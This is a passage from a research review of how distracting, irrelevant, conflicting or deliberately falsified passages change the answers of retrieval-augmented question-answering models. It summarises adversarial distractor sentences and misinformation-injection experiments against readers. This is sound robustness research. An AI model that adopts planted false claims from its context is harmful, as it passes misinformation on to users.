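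The cleanest of the five cases asks whether Tim would enjoy books by C. S. Lewis or John Greene. The reader received the same ten facts both times, so only the entity records differed. These records describe Tim's habit of reading fantasy. The reader correctly chose Lewis the first time, but the second time it answered "No, he prefers fantasy", without connecting Lewis to the genre. In the other four cases, the facts could also have differed, because the system also uses the records to find additional facts.

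In two more cases, the records changed what the reader's answer covered. Asked how Sam deals with the difficulties of living more healthily, the reader mostly described family pressure, physical discomfort and coaching, which the records emphasized, and left out a cooking class that was still among the facts. Asked to describe John, it listed traits such as resilience but omitted his selflessness and devotion to his family.

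Huang and colleagues class the last two questions as ambiguous. One asks how many hikes Joanna has been on, but the conversation mentions hiking five times without making clear how many separate hikes there were. The other asks who Jill is, and the only clue is that a friend brought souvenirs for John and "your Jill". The reference answer is that she is most likely John's partner, but the entity record describes her as an acquaintance, and the reader used that description.

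If the reference answer is right, the record about Jill is misleading text in the sense used here. It is then a kind of case the 2017 inspection didn't document, in which the reader follows text that supports a wrong answer. A record also contributed to one of the five inference failures. The question asked which state Joanna had visited in the summer of 2021, but the record dated a trip near Fort Wayne to the summer of 2022. The reader answered that the notes mentioned no visit. That refusal is defensible given the dates it was shown, though it counts as a corruption.

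Most of the nine cases look different from the eight unexplained corruptions of 2017. The added records were generally on topic and often repeated useful clues. In seven of the nine cases, the reader's input still contained the clues needed to answer, so irrelevant text was not the obvious cause. The records more than doubled the average length of the notes on these questions, from 1,153 tokens to 2,884, which may have contributed.

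Huang and colleagues gave the same notes to Opus 5.5, a stronger model from Anthropic, to find out whether the errors came from the reader or the notes. Opus 5.5 answered all seven unambiguous questions correctly. It connected Lewis with fantasy and Boston with the United States, and it named Indiana as the state Joanna had visited despite the conflicting date. The notes therefore contained enough information to answer these questions, but the weaker reader failed to use it.

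Opus 5.5 did no better on the two ambiguous questions. Given only the facts, it said Jill was likely John's partner, but with the records added, it too called her an acquaintance. A stronger reader can use scattered clues better and still follow a specific statement that is probably wrong. Over all 1,540 questions, the records corrupted 20 of Opus 5.5's answers and 50 of the weaker reader's.

As Huang and colleagues acknowledge, these explanations describe patterns in the answers and don't establish what caused each change. A separate comparison provides better evidence that the records caused the overall drop on the 96 questions. When the selected facts changed but the reader received no records, accuracy stayed at 54.17%. When the facts stayed the same and the reader also received the records, accuracy fell to 50.00% or 51.04%, depending on which facts it had. Experiments with random passages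 also change one piece of text at a time.

Both inspections explained a larger share of the corrections than of the corruptions. In 2017, helpful information accounted for 11 of 14 corrections, while eight of 11 corruptions had no obvious explanation. In the larger ContextFact audit, Huang and colleagues attributed 62 of the 68 corrections to new clues or to better organization and use of existing ones. They explained only 22 of the 50 corruptions, attributing 14 to missed clues or incomplete inference and eight to misleading or competing evidence. Part of the difference may be real, since right answers are more likely than wrong ones to have evidence behind them. Hindsight probably contributes too, because an inspector who knows the right answer can usually find something in the text that points to it.

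### What each rate is a share of

The studies use different denominators to report corrupted answers, so their percentages are not directly comparable. The corrector introduced an error in 43 of the 450 answers it changed (9.6%). Those 43 errors affected 1.2% of all questions. The entity records corrupted the weaker reader's answers to nine of the 96 questions in one category (9.4%).

| | Corrections | Corruptions | Corruptions as a share of flips | Share of right answers corrupted |
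|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 reader, 25 inspected changes | 14 | 11 | 44% | Unknown |
| 2020 corrector, 3,456 questions | 109 | 43 | 28% | About 2% |
| ContextFact, 96 background-knowledge questions | 6 | 9 | 60% | 17% |
| ContextFact, all 1,540 questions | 68 | 50 | 42% | About 4% |

The last column gives the risk to a right answer, which can't be calculated for the 2017 inspection because Weissenborn and colleagues don't report how many answers changed in total, or how many right answers the abstracts left untouched. Their 11 corruptions could have come from a few dozen changed answers or from thousands. The ContextFact rows show that the risk also depends on the choice of questions. The same reader with the same kinds of notes lost 17% of its right answers on questions that required background knowledge, but only about 4% overall.

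## Experiments that insert unrelated or related passages

Experimenters can choose which text to add, which avoids much of the guesswork about what changed an answer. They usually start with questions that the reader answers correctly when given the gold passage, then add distractors of a known kind and count how many right answers become wrong. The gold passage stays in the input, so any loss comes from the added text. Adding two kinds of distractor in equal numbers also shows whether their content matters or whether any extra text does the same damage.

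The design is artificial in one respect. It guarantees a gold passage, and real searches often fail to find one.

### Random passages and passages with matching words

Oh and Thorne (2023), in *Detrimental Contexts in Open-Domain Question Answering*, ran a pilot experiment on 2,539 questions from Natural Questions. Their reader, Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), pairs each passage with the question, encodes each pair separately, and combines the encodings when it writes the answer. The order of the passages does not affect its answer. Oh and Thorne added one to four passages to the gold passage. They drew some at random from the whole collection and found the others with BM25, a standard search formula that favors texts sharing the question's words, especially rare ones. They kept only the BM25 passages that lacked the answer.

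They then took the questions that FiD had answered correctly from the gold passage alone, and measured how many of its answers changed:

| Passages added | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random** | 0.75% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| **Matching words, no answer (BM25)** | 8.3% | 12.5% | 14.8% | 15.9% |

Adding one BM25 passage changed 11 times as many answers as adding one random passage. With four BM25 passages, the reader changed about one in six of its correct answers, even though the gold passage was still included. Adding the first passage caused about half of those changes.

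The measure counts any change in the output, so it may include a few answers that changed only in wording. Oh and Thorne interpret the increase as right answers becoming wrong, and EM fell steadily as they added BM25 passages. With random passages, EM rose negligibly, so these passages probably corrected about as many answers as the few they corrupted.

Some BM25 passages also helped. Oh and Thorne added passages one by one and counted the questions that FiD had answered correctly at least once. This count kept rising, which shows that FiD got some questions wrong with the gold passage alone but right after a passage without the answer was added. The increase is weak evidence of how often such passages help, because each addition gave FiD another chance to be right and the count could not fall.

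FiD was trained on sets of search results, many of which presumably lacked the answer. This training may explain part of its resistance to random text, and other reader models could be more easily affected. Oh and Thorne also tested the ranked results of real retrievers, where nobody knows in advance which passages will harm the answers.

### Sentences written to distract

Before retrieval became common, researchers were already adding text to passages that contained the answer to a question. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), Jia and Liang added sentences to SQuAD paragraphs. They wrote these sentences by replacing the names and nouns in a question with similar ones, then turning the result into a statement with an invented answer. For a question about which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, the original paragraph gave the answer as John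 Elway. They added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV, and one of the tested systems changed its answer from Elway to Dean. Across sixteen systems, the average F1 fell from 75% to 36%, as Marcus recounts in *Power in Numbers* (2024).

The Jeff Dean sentence describes a different player at a different event, so it is related but uninformative. Such sentences mostly did not mislead people. Human F1 fell by 13.1 points when the test counted the worst result from up to five altered paragraphs per question. That figure overstates the effect, because someone is likely to make an unrelated mistake in five attempts. With a single altered paragraph per question, human F1 fell by only 3.4 points.

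Marcus repeated the experiment with ELECTRA-Small, a later reader, whose F1 fell from 83.9% to about 29%. In a check of 100 wrong answers, 96 came from the added sentence. But in 29 of those, the sentence kept some of the question's nouns and could be read as a false answer. For example, one question was about how committees in the Scottish Parliament compare with those in other systems, and the added sentence compared them to elephants. Such text is misleading, and a reader given only the paragraph has some reason to answer from it.

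Jia and Liang wrote their sentences to fool reader models, so their results show how bad the problem can get, not how common it is. Ordinary documents can also cause wrong answers. According to Oh and Thorne, Sauchuk and colleagues used the term "damaging retrieval" in 2022 for cases where a model has a passage with the right answer but answers wrongly because of another document that is on the subject and contains no evidence.

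Irrelevant text affects arithmetic as well as picking names out of a text. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added irrelevant information to school arithmetic problems and found that language models became much less accurate. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information helped somewhat.

### Random documents that seemed to help

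The pilot with FiD suggests that random passages are nearly harmless. Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, reported something stranger, that they can make a reader more accurate. The experiment used 10,000 questions from Natural Questions and four language models with up to seven billion parameters. To each gold passage it added either random Wikipedia passages or related ones, meaning the highest-ranked search results that lacked the answer. The question always came at the end of the input, and the position of the gold passage varied. These are the accuracies for Llama 2 7B:

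| Passages added | Related, gold passage last | Random, gold passage last | Related, gold passage first | Random, gold passage first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 56.4% | 56.4% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| **1** | 42.8% | 48.6% | 45.9% | 47.3% |
| **4** | 38.0% | 52.2% | 27.5% | 31.1% |
| **14** | 41.2% | 58.6% | 25.8% | 35.3% |

Related passages lowered accuracy in every position. Random passages often lowered it substantially too. When the gold passage came first, four random passages lowered accuracy almost as much as four related ones. Random passages raised accuracy, by about two points, only when there were many of them and the gold passage came last, right before the question.

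Among the other models, when the gold passage came last, MPT's accuracy rose from 21.5% to 29.3% with four random passages. Phi-2 gained less than two points at best, and Falcon lost accuracy with any number of random passages.

The paper's best-known figure, a gain of "up to 35%", comes from a separate test without a guaranteed gold passage. Adding 15 random passages to four search results raised Llama 2's accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%, a relative increase of about 35%. Random Reddit posts worked slightly better than Wikipedia passages, and strings of random words also helped. Cuconasu and colleagues suggest that the extra text may keep the model's attention from concentrating too narrowly, but they have not established why it helps.

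In one of their examples, the gold passage says that Han Solo won the Millennium Falcon, a spaceship in *Star Wars*, from Lando Calrissian. When the model had only this passage and was asked who owned the ship before Solo, it answered "Han Solo". It answered correctly after receiving two more documents, one about a novelist and the other about versions of the Android operating system, although neither contained anything that could have informed the answer.

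A simpler explanation for the gains is that the scores without random passages were too low. Llama 2 answered only 56% of questions correctly when its only passage contained the answer. It had instructions to answer in at most five tokens and to write "NO-RES" if the documents did not contain the answer, and the software cut off every output after 15 tokens. Mazuryk and colleagues reproduced the gains and then changed these settings.

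Under the original settings, Llama 3 8B scored 14.6% with the gold passage alone and 68.7% with 12 random passages added. Most of its wrong outputs in the first case had nothing to do with the question. In 73.6% of its outputs, the model wrote a blank line to be filled in, such as a row of underscores followed by a reminder about the five-token limit. The random passages apparently pushed it out of this habit. Mazuryk and colleagues then put the input into the chat format that these models expect, allowed 100 tokens of output, and removed both the five-token limit and the "NO-RES" option:

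| Reader | Gold passage alone | With 14 random passages |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 2 7B** | 81.3% | 78.9% |
| **Llama 3 8B** | 87.0% | 85.1% |
| **Mistral 7B** | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| **Falcon 3 7B** | 85.7% | 83.2% |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | 87.1% | 86.8% |

All five readers were more accurate than under the original settings, and random passages no longer helped any of them. Adding fourteen random passages lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 2.6 points.

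The results depend on the wording of the instructions. With a second version, which let the models express uncertainty, adding 14 random passages raised Qwen 2.5's accuracy by 2.2 points and lowered Llama 2's by 5.0.

Mazuryk and colleagues also concluded that the original gains did not come from storing the models' parameters at reduced precision. Their figures support this for MPT but not clearly for Llama 2. At the higher precision, Llama 2 no longer gained from random passages, scoring 60.9% with the gold passage alone and 53.6% with 14 random ones added.

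*Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG* (2024) added five documents at a time to the gold documents, choosing them from different levels of similarity to the question. Documents from every level lowered correctness.

These results suggest that random passages slightly harm most readers under sensible settings, and that much of the reported benefit came from readers that were failing to produce a usable answer without them. The same problem can affect any count of answer flips, because if a reader could answer correctly but didn't output the answer in a usable form, a change in the input that fixes the format will look like a correction.

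### What makes a related passage distracting

"Related" covers a wide range, from a passage that shares a few words with the question to one that all but names a wrong answer. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *How Easily do Irrelevant Inputs Skew the Responses of Large Language Models?*, divided this range into three grades. They first collected each model's closed-book answers to questions about people, places and works. Then they asked the questions again with one irrelevant passage. For the question of which city the basketball player Julius Erving was born in, the passages were:

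- **Unrelated:** a search result about another man, C. J. Bonaparte, and his homes in and around Baltimore.
- **Partially related:** a paragraph about Erving that leaves out his birthplace, followed by the opening of Wikipedia's article on Baltimore.
- **Related:** a text by GPT-4 Turbo that links Erving to Baltimore without saying he was born there, for example through a memorable game he played in the city.

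Wu and colleagues chose the passage for the first grade because it closely resembled the question, so it is closer to the topic than the grade's name suggests and much closer than a random passage would be.

The models chose between their earlier answer, the wrong answer suggested by the passage (here Baltimore) and "I'm not sure". The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model switched to the wrong answer, followed by the percentage in which it was unsure, on one of the two question sets:

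| Passage | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini Pro | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unrelated** | 8.2 / 9.0 | 5.5 / 72.3 | 5.3 / 74.2 | 72.2 / 5.6 |
| **Partially related** | 8.5 / 15.3 | 10.0 / 59.2 | 5.9 / 58.8 | 85.1 / 0.9 |
| **Related** | 15.0 / 9.2 | 22.5 / 28.3 | 10.3 / 45.3 | 83.5 / 0.9 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that closely related passages mislead models more than unrelated ones, and models did switch to the wrong answer more often with related passages. But if "I'm not sure" also counts as losing the earlier answer, unrelated passages had the larger effect on two of the four models. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost its earlier answer in 77.8% of cases with an unrelated passage and 50.8% with a related one, and Gemini Pro shows the same pattern. Related passages made these two models more likely to choose a wrong answer and less likely to answer "I'm not sure."

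Some of the closed-book answers were wrong, so these percentages don't measure how often the passages turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The multiple-choice format also inflates them by showing the model the wrong answer. In a harder test with three related passages and one passage supporting the model's earlier answer, Llama 2 switched answers in 42.4% of cases with multiple choice and 14.1% when it wrote its own answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo switched in 5.5% and 2.7% of cases, respectively.

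GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its answer in 22.5% of cases when given one related passage, but in only 1.7% when it also had a passage supporting its earlier answer. Experiments that always include a gold passage may therefore understate the effect of distractors when a search finds nothing else.

Amiraz and colleagues replaced grades like these with a continuous score for each passage, which they call its distracting effect. They instruct a model to answer a question q from an irrelevant passage p, and to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage does not contain the answer. The score is the probability that the model fails to decline:

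DE_q(p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

A passage scores 0.97 if the model gives "NO-RESPONSE" a probability of 0.03. The score takes little compute because the model processes the prompt without generating any text. It also requires no assumptions about what the model already knows.

The score measures a model's willingness to answer, not whether it was misled, so a model that ignores the instruction and answers correctly from memory also gets a high score. Amiraz and colleagues reply that this tendency should affect all passages for one question about equally, so they use the score to rank passages for the same question. This reply is less convincing for their later division into "weak" and "hard" distractors, because that division uses the same fixed cut-offs for all questions.

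They obtained distractors in three ways, excluding any passage that stated or implied the right answer:

- **Ordinary search.** They took the highest-ranked irrelevant passage from Wikipedia, with or without a reranker, a second model that reorders the top results.
- **Search skewed away from the answer.** Their retriever represents questions and passages as vectors and looks for passages close to the question. In the version that worked best, they subtracted the vector of the right answer from that of the question, so that the search would favor passages related to the question but not to its answer.
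- **Writing new passages.** They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, write four types. One type discussed the topic without the answer. The others mentioned a wrong answer in a hypothetical situation, as a denied misconception, or as an uncertain possibility.

Ordinary search produced some of the most distracting passages. Irrelevant passages near the top of the ranking were more distracting than those further down, and reranking made the top ones even more distracting. An irrelevant passage ranks highly because it resembles an answer, and that resemblance may also mislead the model answering the question. But no single method found the most distracting passage for every question. For about 48% of questions, another method found a more distracting passage than reranked search did.

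Among the written passages, those that presented a wrong answer as uncertain were the most distracting on average, and those that only discussed the topic were the least. Skewed search was also poor at finding distracting passages. A shared topic is evidently not enough to make a passage distracting. It seems to matter more whether the passage offers something that could pass for an answer, as the related passages about Erving and Baltimore do. The passages from ordinary search probably vary in this respect, because Amiraz and colleagues removed those containing the right answer but not those that suggested a wrong one.

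Amiraz and colleagues ranked passages by how much they distracted each of seven models, which came from three families and had 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. They found strong correlations between the rankings and concluded that the distracting effect is largely a property of the passage and depends little on the model.

That is true of the rankings, but the scores themselves can differ widely between models. One written passage discusses the belief that Willie Nelson's song "On the Road Again" first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, and describes it as incorrect. As a distractor for the question of which film has the song, the passage scored 0.97 with the 3B version of Llama, 0.31 with the 8B version and 0.04 with the 70B version. Falcon 3 3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II* even when it was also given a gold passage naming the right film, *Honeysuckle Rose*.

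### Accuracy lost when the gold passage is present

Amiraz and colleagues tested whether the score predicts real errors by adding one distractor alongside the gold passage for questions from Natural Questions. They called a distractor weak if it scored below 0.2 and hard if above 0.8. Because position affects accuracy, they tried both orders and averaged the results.

| Reader | Accuracy with the gold passage alone | Points lost with a weak distractor | Points lost with a hard distractor |
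|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.2 3B** | 82.6% | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 80.6% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 81.1% | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| **Falcon 3 3B** | 78.5% | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| **Falcon 3 7B** | 84.1% | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| **Qwen 2.5 3B** | 80.9% | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | 82.4% | 2.0 | 8.7 |

A single hard distractor lowered scores by 5.9 to 11.5 points, and a weak one by 0.5 to 5.4. Within each family, larger models lost fewer points to a hard distractor, but Llama's loss fell only from 6.7 points at 8 billion parameters to 5.9 at 70 billion. These are net changes, so the readers may have lost more right answers than the table shows. The same research group also used hard distractors to train more resistant readers.

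A model may be easier to distract when the answer was not in its training data. Researchers usually cannot check this because developers rarely publish that data. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, used nanochat, a family of small language models trained on a public collection of educational web pages. They searched this collection for the answers to questions from Natural Questions and SQuAD, and ran their distractor test only on questions whose answers they found. The reader was a nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters. Each distractor was a 200-word extract from a highly ranked BM25 result that did not contain the answer. Another language model judged whether the reader's answers were correct.

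On Natural Questions, the reader scored 22.6% without any text and 19.4% with only a distractor, a net loss of about one in seven of its right answers. With only the passage containing the answer, it scored 49.2%. Placing one distractor between that passage and the question lowered the score to 44.7%, and four distractors lowered it to 37.8%. Having seen the answer in training therefore did not protect this model, but it remembered few of the answers, and a larger model that recalled them more reliably might resist distractors better. Gu and colleagues didn't include random passages, so their test can't separate the effect of related content from that of extra length.

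Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) aimed to separate those two effects in *MUDDLE*. Their 270 questions concern long documents such as reports and scientific papers. They added two or four whole documents to each question, each 10 to 40 pages long. The related documents shared the source's topic but did not contain the answer. The random documents were the related documents of other questions, so both kinds came from the same pool and had similar lengths. The readers were gpt-5-mini, gemini-3.5-flash and grok-4.3, for which the paper gives no parameter counts.

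| Added documents | gpt-5-mini | gemini-3.5-flash | grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 76.3% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| **2 random** | 76.7% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| **2 related** | 73.7% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
| **4 random** | 74.8% | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| **4 related** | 70.7% | 72.6% | 68.2% |

gpt-5-mini's accuracy was 3.0 points lower with two related documents than with two random ones, and 4.1 points lower with four related documents than with four random ones. The difference is statistically significant when both comparisons are combined (p = 0.016). The other two models show no consistent difference. Grok-4.3 lost accuracy with four related documents, but most of that loss also occurred with four random ones.

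These effects are small and come from a small test. The 4.1-point difference for gpt-5-mini amounts to 11 questions, and Luo and colleagues ran each condition only once. The related documents were also slightly longer, by about 11% of the total text when there were two. At most, the results suggest that the difference between related and random text probably persists in at least one recent commercial model, at a modest size. The figures aren't directly comparable with the 15.9% that Oh and Thorne found, which is the share of right answers that changed. Luo and colleagues measured net changes in accuracy, on much longer documents and with a different kind of question.

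### The "unrelated" abstracts of 2017

The 2017 inspection by Weissenborn and colleagues seems to contradict these experiments. They attributed eight of their 11 corruptions to difficulty with "unrelated background information", whereas unrelated passages changed at most 2% of right answers in the pilot by Oh and Thorne.

Much of the conflict probably comes from different uses of the word "unrelated". Oh and Thorne drew their random passages from an entire collection. The 2017 reader fetched abstracts about its own candidate answers, such as Denmark and Vanuatu for the question about Prince Philip's birthplace. Such abstracts are related but uninformative, which makes them more like the BM25 passages in the pilot, which changed between 8.3% and 15.9% of right answers, than like the random ones. If most of the abstracts behind the eight corruptions were like this, the 2017 inspection and the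 later experiments agree.

There are reasons to doubt this interpretation. The closest later equivalent of a 2017 abstract is the partially related text of Wu and colleagues, which includes Wikipedia's introduction to a wrong answer. On at least one of the two question sets, this text made three of the four models little or no more likely to switch than the passage about another person did. Some of the 2017 abstracts must also have been unrelated, because they described things that only shared a candidate's name. Finally, the 2017 reader merged the words of all its abstracts before it chose an answer, while FiD encodes each passage separately, so unrelated text may have disturbed the older reader more easily.

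Relabelling the original cases would settle part of the question. Annotators who didn't know whether an answer had improved or worsened could sort the abstracts into informative, related but uninformative, unrelated and misleading. They would have at most 1,200 abstracts to read, up to 48 for each of the 25 changes. If nearly all the abstracts in the eight corruptions were related, "unrelated" was just loose wording. If the reader was given only unrelated abstracts in some of them, those cases would be much better evidence that unrelated text can corrupt an answer. The annotators might also find abstracts that supported a wrong answer, which would mean the reader was misled rather than just distracted.

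The 2017 paper includes the abstracts for only one question, so labeling the rest would require the original records or a rebuilt version of the reader. Labels alone also wouldn't be enough to tell which abstract changed an answer, since most cases probably contained more than one kind. Finding out would require rerunning the reader on the same questions, removing one kind of abstract at a time or replacing it with random ones.

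## Comparison with false and conflicting passages

A passage that supports a wrong answer gives a reader some reason to change its answer, and an irrelevant passage gives none. Comparing the two shows how much of the damage depends on what the text claims. A count of lost answers is too coarse for this, because a reader can lose a right answer in three ways. Suppose it knows that the Danube flows through Vienna:

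| Failure | Supplied text | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Adoption** | "Vienna stands on the Elbe" | "The Elbe" |
| **Abstention** | A passage about bread dough | "Not enough information" |
| **Unsupported change** | A passage about Vienna's coffee houses | "The Rhine" |

In an unsupported change, the reader switches to a wrong answer that no passage supports, even though the answer may appear in the text. For example, a reader might see that Julius Erving played a memorable game in Baltimore and answer that he was born there. This is an unsupported change, but searching the text for "Baltimore" would misclassify it as adoption.

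All three failures score zero on accuracy, but they call for different responses. When a system adopts a false answer from a passage, the error can be traced to that passage. When it abstains, the user at least knows that something is wrong. When it changes to an answer that no passage supports, the error can't be traced to a source and the user gets no warning.

### One added passage

In 2024, Park and Lee, in *Toward Robust RALMs*, compared irrelevant and false passages in the same systems. They gave each reader the five highest-ranked Wikipedia documents for a question, kept the questions it answered correctly, and added one more document. Some of the added documents were random, meaning that the retriever had fetched them for other questions. Others were related but uninformative. For a question about the first Nobel Prize in physics, the related passage described the first winner of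 the Fields Medal in mathematics. The conflicting documents supported a plausible wrong answer. The table gives the share of right answers that each reader lost on Natural Questions:

| Reader | Random | Related | Conflicting | Adopted the false answer | Changed in another way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral 7B** | 5.2% | 10.7% | 31.7% | 25.6% | 6.1% |
| **Orca 2 7B** | 5.4% | 10.9% | 30.6% | 23.6% | 7.0% |
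| **Qwen 1.5 7B** | 7.3% | 13.7% | 33.6% | 24.4% | 9.2% |
| **Gemma 7B** | 9.2% | 21.5% | 42.1% | 33.5% | 8.7% |
| **Llama 2 70B** | 5.1% | 8.8% | 26.0% | 18.6% | 7.4% |
| **Qwen 1.5 72B** | 3.2% | 8.6% | 17.4% | 12.4% | 5.0% |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 2.7% | 9.1% | 25.2% | 16.1% | 9.0% |

The last two columns break down the losses caused by conflicting documents. For every reader, a conflicting document caused two to three times as much loss as a related one, and a related one caused more loss than a random one.

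The comparison has two flaws. The instructions for the random and related documents allowed the answer "unanswerable", while those for the conflicting documents did not. This matters because Gemma lost only 16.2% of its right answers when it was given related documents with instructions that did not allow "unanswerable". Also, a language model wrote the related documents, so some of them may contain false statements.

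In roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the losses to conflicting documents, the system adopted the document's false claim. The remaining losses, 5% to 9% of right answers, became refusals or different wrong answers. Random documents caused losses of about that size, so some of these may come from the extra text rather than its false claim.

An older experiment also separated the effect of false content from that of extra text. In *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation*, Pan, Kan and colleagues (2023) paired each true passage with either three random passages or three falsified versions of itself. Five extractive readers scored 12 to 18 EM points lower with the falsified versions than with the random passages, and people scored 17 points lower.

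### Instructions to rely on the text

Irrelevant text can look worse than false text if accuracy is the only measure. *In RAG We Trust?* tests Llama 3.1 8B on 37 questions, mostly about well-known people and places, with three passages per question. When all three passages contained inserted errors, 28% of the previously right answers stayed right. None did when all three were true but off-topic, because the model declined to answer every time.

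Since the model was told to answer only from the text, it was right to decline when the passages were off-topic. It followed the instruction even when that meant withholding answers it knew, and it made no unsupported changes to its answers. The result doesn't show how off-topic text would affect a model that was free to use its memory.

Separating refusals from errors also changes the comparison between closed-book answers and ordinary retrieval, in which the closed-book model came out about six points ahead:

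| | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Closed-book** | 83.7% | 0% | 16.3% |
| **Retrieved passages, no inserted errors** | 77.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% |

With retrieved passages, the model gave fewer right answers but also fewer wrong ones. Someone who prefers a refusal to an error might reasonably choose retrieval here. But the closed-book instruction to use the model's own knowledge probably accounts for some of the difference in refusals. A fairer test would let the model use its own knowledge in both conditions.

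Other models follow such instructions much less reliably. Park and Lee asked models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents didn't contain the answer. When none of the five documents contained the answer string, GPT-4o-mini replied "unanswerable" for 44% of Natural Questions items, gave a wrong answer for 54%, and gave the right answer for 2%. Llama 2 7B gave a wrong answer for 96%. These documents were top search results, so most were presumably related to the question and more likely to mislead the models than passages on other topics. The documents didn't necessarily corrupt these answers, because the models may not have known the right ones without them.

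Adding another related passage can cause errors even when a model had correctly refused to answer from unhelpful documents. GPT-4o-mini then answered 15% of the questions it had correctly refused when the added passage was related, and 7% when it was random. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 51% and 25%.

Instructions also affect how often models adopt false claims. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave each model questions it had answered correctly without text, adding a passage in which one statement supported a wrong answer. Models were told either to treat the documents as the main source of truth, even if they seemed mistaken, or that they could override the documents with their own knowledge. On TriviaQA, GPT-5.6 adopted the wrong answer for about 20% of the questions under the first instruction and 8% under the second. The rates were 16% and 6% for Claude Opus 4.6,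 and 38% and 26% for Llama 3 8B.

The document-first instruction brought little benefit when the documents were unaltered. Average accuracy on TriviaQA differed by at most about half a point between the two instructions for commercial models, open models and models trained specially for search.

Asking a model to check a passage before using it can make its answers worse. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) compared an instruction that let models resolve conflicts using their own knowledge with one that told them to check the passage and then either answer from it or abstain. On events from before the models' training cutoffs, the checking instruction raised the rate at which GPT-5.1 adopted false answers from 42.7% to 74.8%. It also lowered the model's accuracy with true passages from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because the model abstained.

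On 186 questions, GPT-5.1 answered correctly with either passage under the first instruction, but under the checking instruction it adopted the false answer from the false passage and declined to answer from the true one. Checking whether a passage is coherent and sufficient evidently does little to establish whether it is true. On events after the cutoffs, where the models rarely knew the answer, the checking instruction reduced adoption of false answers in three of six models, mostly by making them abstain. The damage on earlier events is one reason some remedies weigh a model's memory against the text.

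### The effect of more corrupted passages

*In RAG We Trust?* also measures how the damage grows as more of the three passages contain errors (substituted names, changed numbers and inserted negations). In the table, the share of right answers lost covers only questions the model answered correctly with the original passages. The other two percentages cover all runs.

| Passages with errors | Runs | Right answers lost | Repeated a false detail | Declined |
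|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 418 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
| **1** | 511 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| **2** | 289 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| **3** | 105 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

In the top row, the software tried to insert an error but found nothing it could change, so the model received the original passages. The 0.4% is therefore an estimate of how often answers change by chance. An earlier version of the study had no such control because a rounding rule put an error into at least one passage in every run, including the baseline runs that were meant to have none.

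Systems refused to answer more often as the number of altered passages rose, but they repeated false details most often when there were two. Repeating false details therefore probably explains only part of the loss with three altered passages. The study may undercount this repetition, because about half of the runs with three altered passages used negations, and the automatic check for these detected only explicit wording.

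Adoption and abstention can also occur in the same answer. In 57.6% of the answers that repeated a false detail, the model also abstained, for example by quoting the false value and then calling the context insufficient. Researchers who assign each answer to a single category have to decide whether to count such answers as adoption or abstention.

The steady rise in the table is partly due to differences between the questions in each row. The model declined 31.3% of the time in the top row, where no passages had been changed, but only 12.2% of the time when all the questions received their original passages. The questions whose passages had nothing to alter were evidently harder to answer from the text. The sample is also small, and the 95% interval for the 72.0% figure runs from 51.5% to 92.0%. The errors clearly did serious damage, but the exact rate per passage is uncertain.

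### Misleading and irrelevant Reddit posts

None of these experiments measures how often each kind of text turns up. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGuard, a dataset of 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates and 16,331 Reddit posts found by searching the web for those claims. The reader has to decide whether each claim is true or false, and the correct answers come from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The dataset labels 16.4% of the posts as supporting, 11.1% as misleading and 72.5% as irrelevant.

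The readers received either no post, one of the posts linked to the claim, or one of its misleading posts:

| Reader | No post | One post with any label | One misleading post |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 1.5 Flash** | 61.1% | 52.4% | 30.6% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 67.3% | 53.2% | 46.0% |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 74.5% | 51.2% | 37.1% |
| **Llama 3 8B** | 62.5% | 61.1% | 36.8% |
| **Mistral 7B** | 64.0% | 51.6% | 28.2% |

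Misleading posts pushed every reader's accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing, and Zeng and colleagues emphasise this susceptibility. They didn't test irrelevant posts alone, but a rough estimate from their figures suggests that irrelevant posts caused more of the total loss of accuracy than misleading ones did.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell by 23.3 points when it received posts with any label. It fell by 37.5 points with misleading posts, but these made up only 11.1% of the posts, so they would account for about 4 of the 23 points (0.111 × 37.5). Supporting posts should have raised accuracy, so the irrelevant posts would account for the remaining 19 points or more. By the same calculation, misleading posts account for 17% to 39% of the loss for Claude, GPT-4o mini, Gemini and Mistral. Llama 3 is the exception because its overall loss was only 1.4 points, less than the loss expected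 from misleading posts alone.

This estimate assumes that the tested posts had the same mix of labels as the whole dataset, and that claims with many posts are no harder than others. Some of the loss may also come from models declining to judge a claim from an unhelpful post, because the scoring counted any response other than "true" or "false" as wrong.

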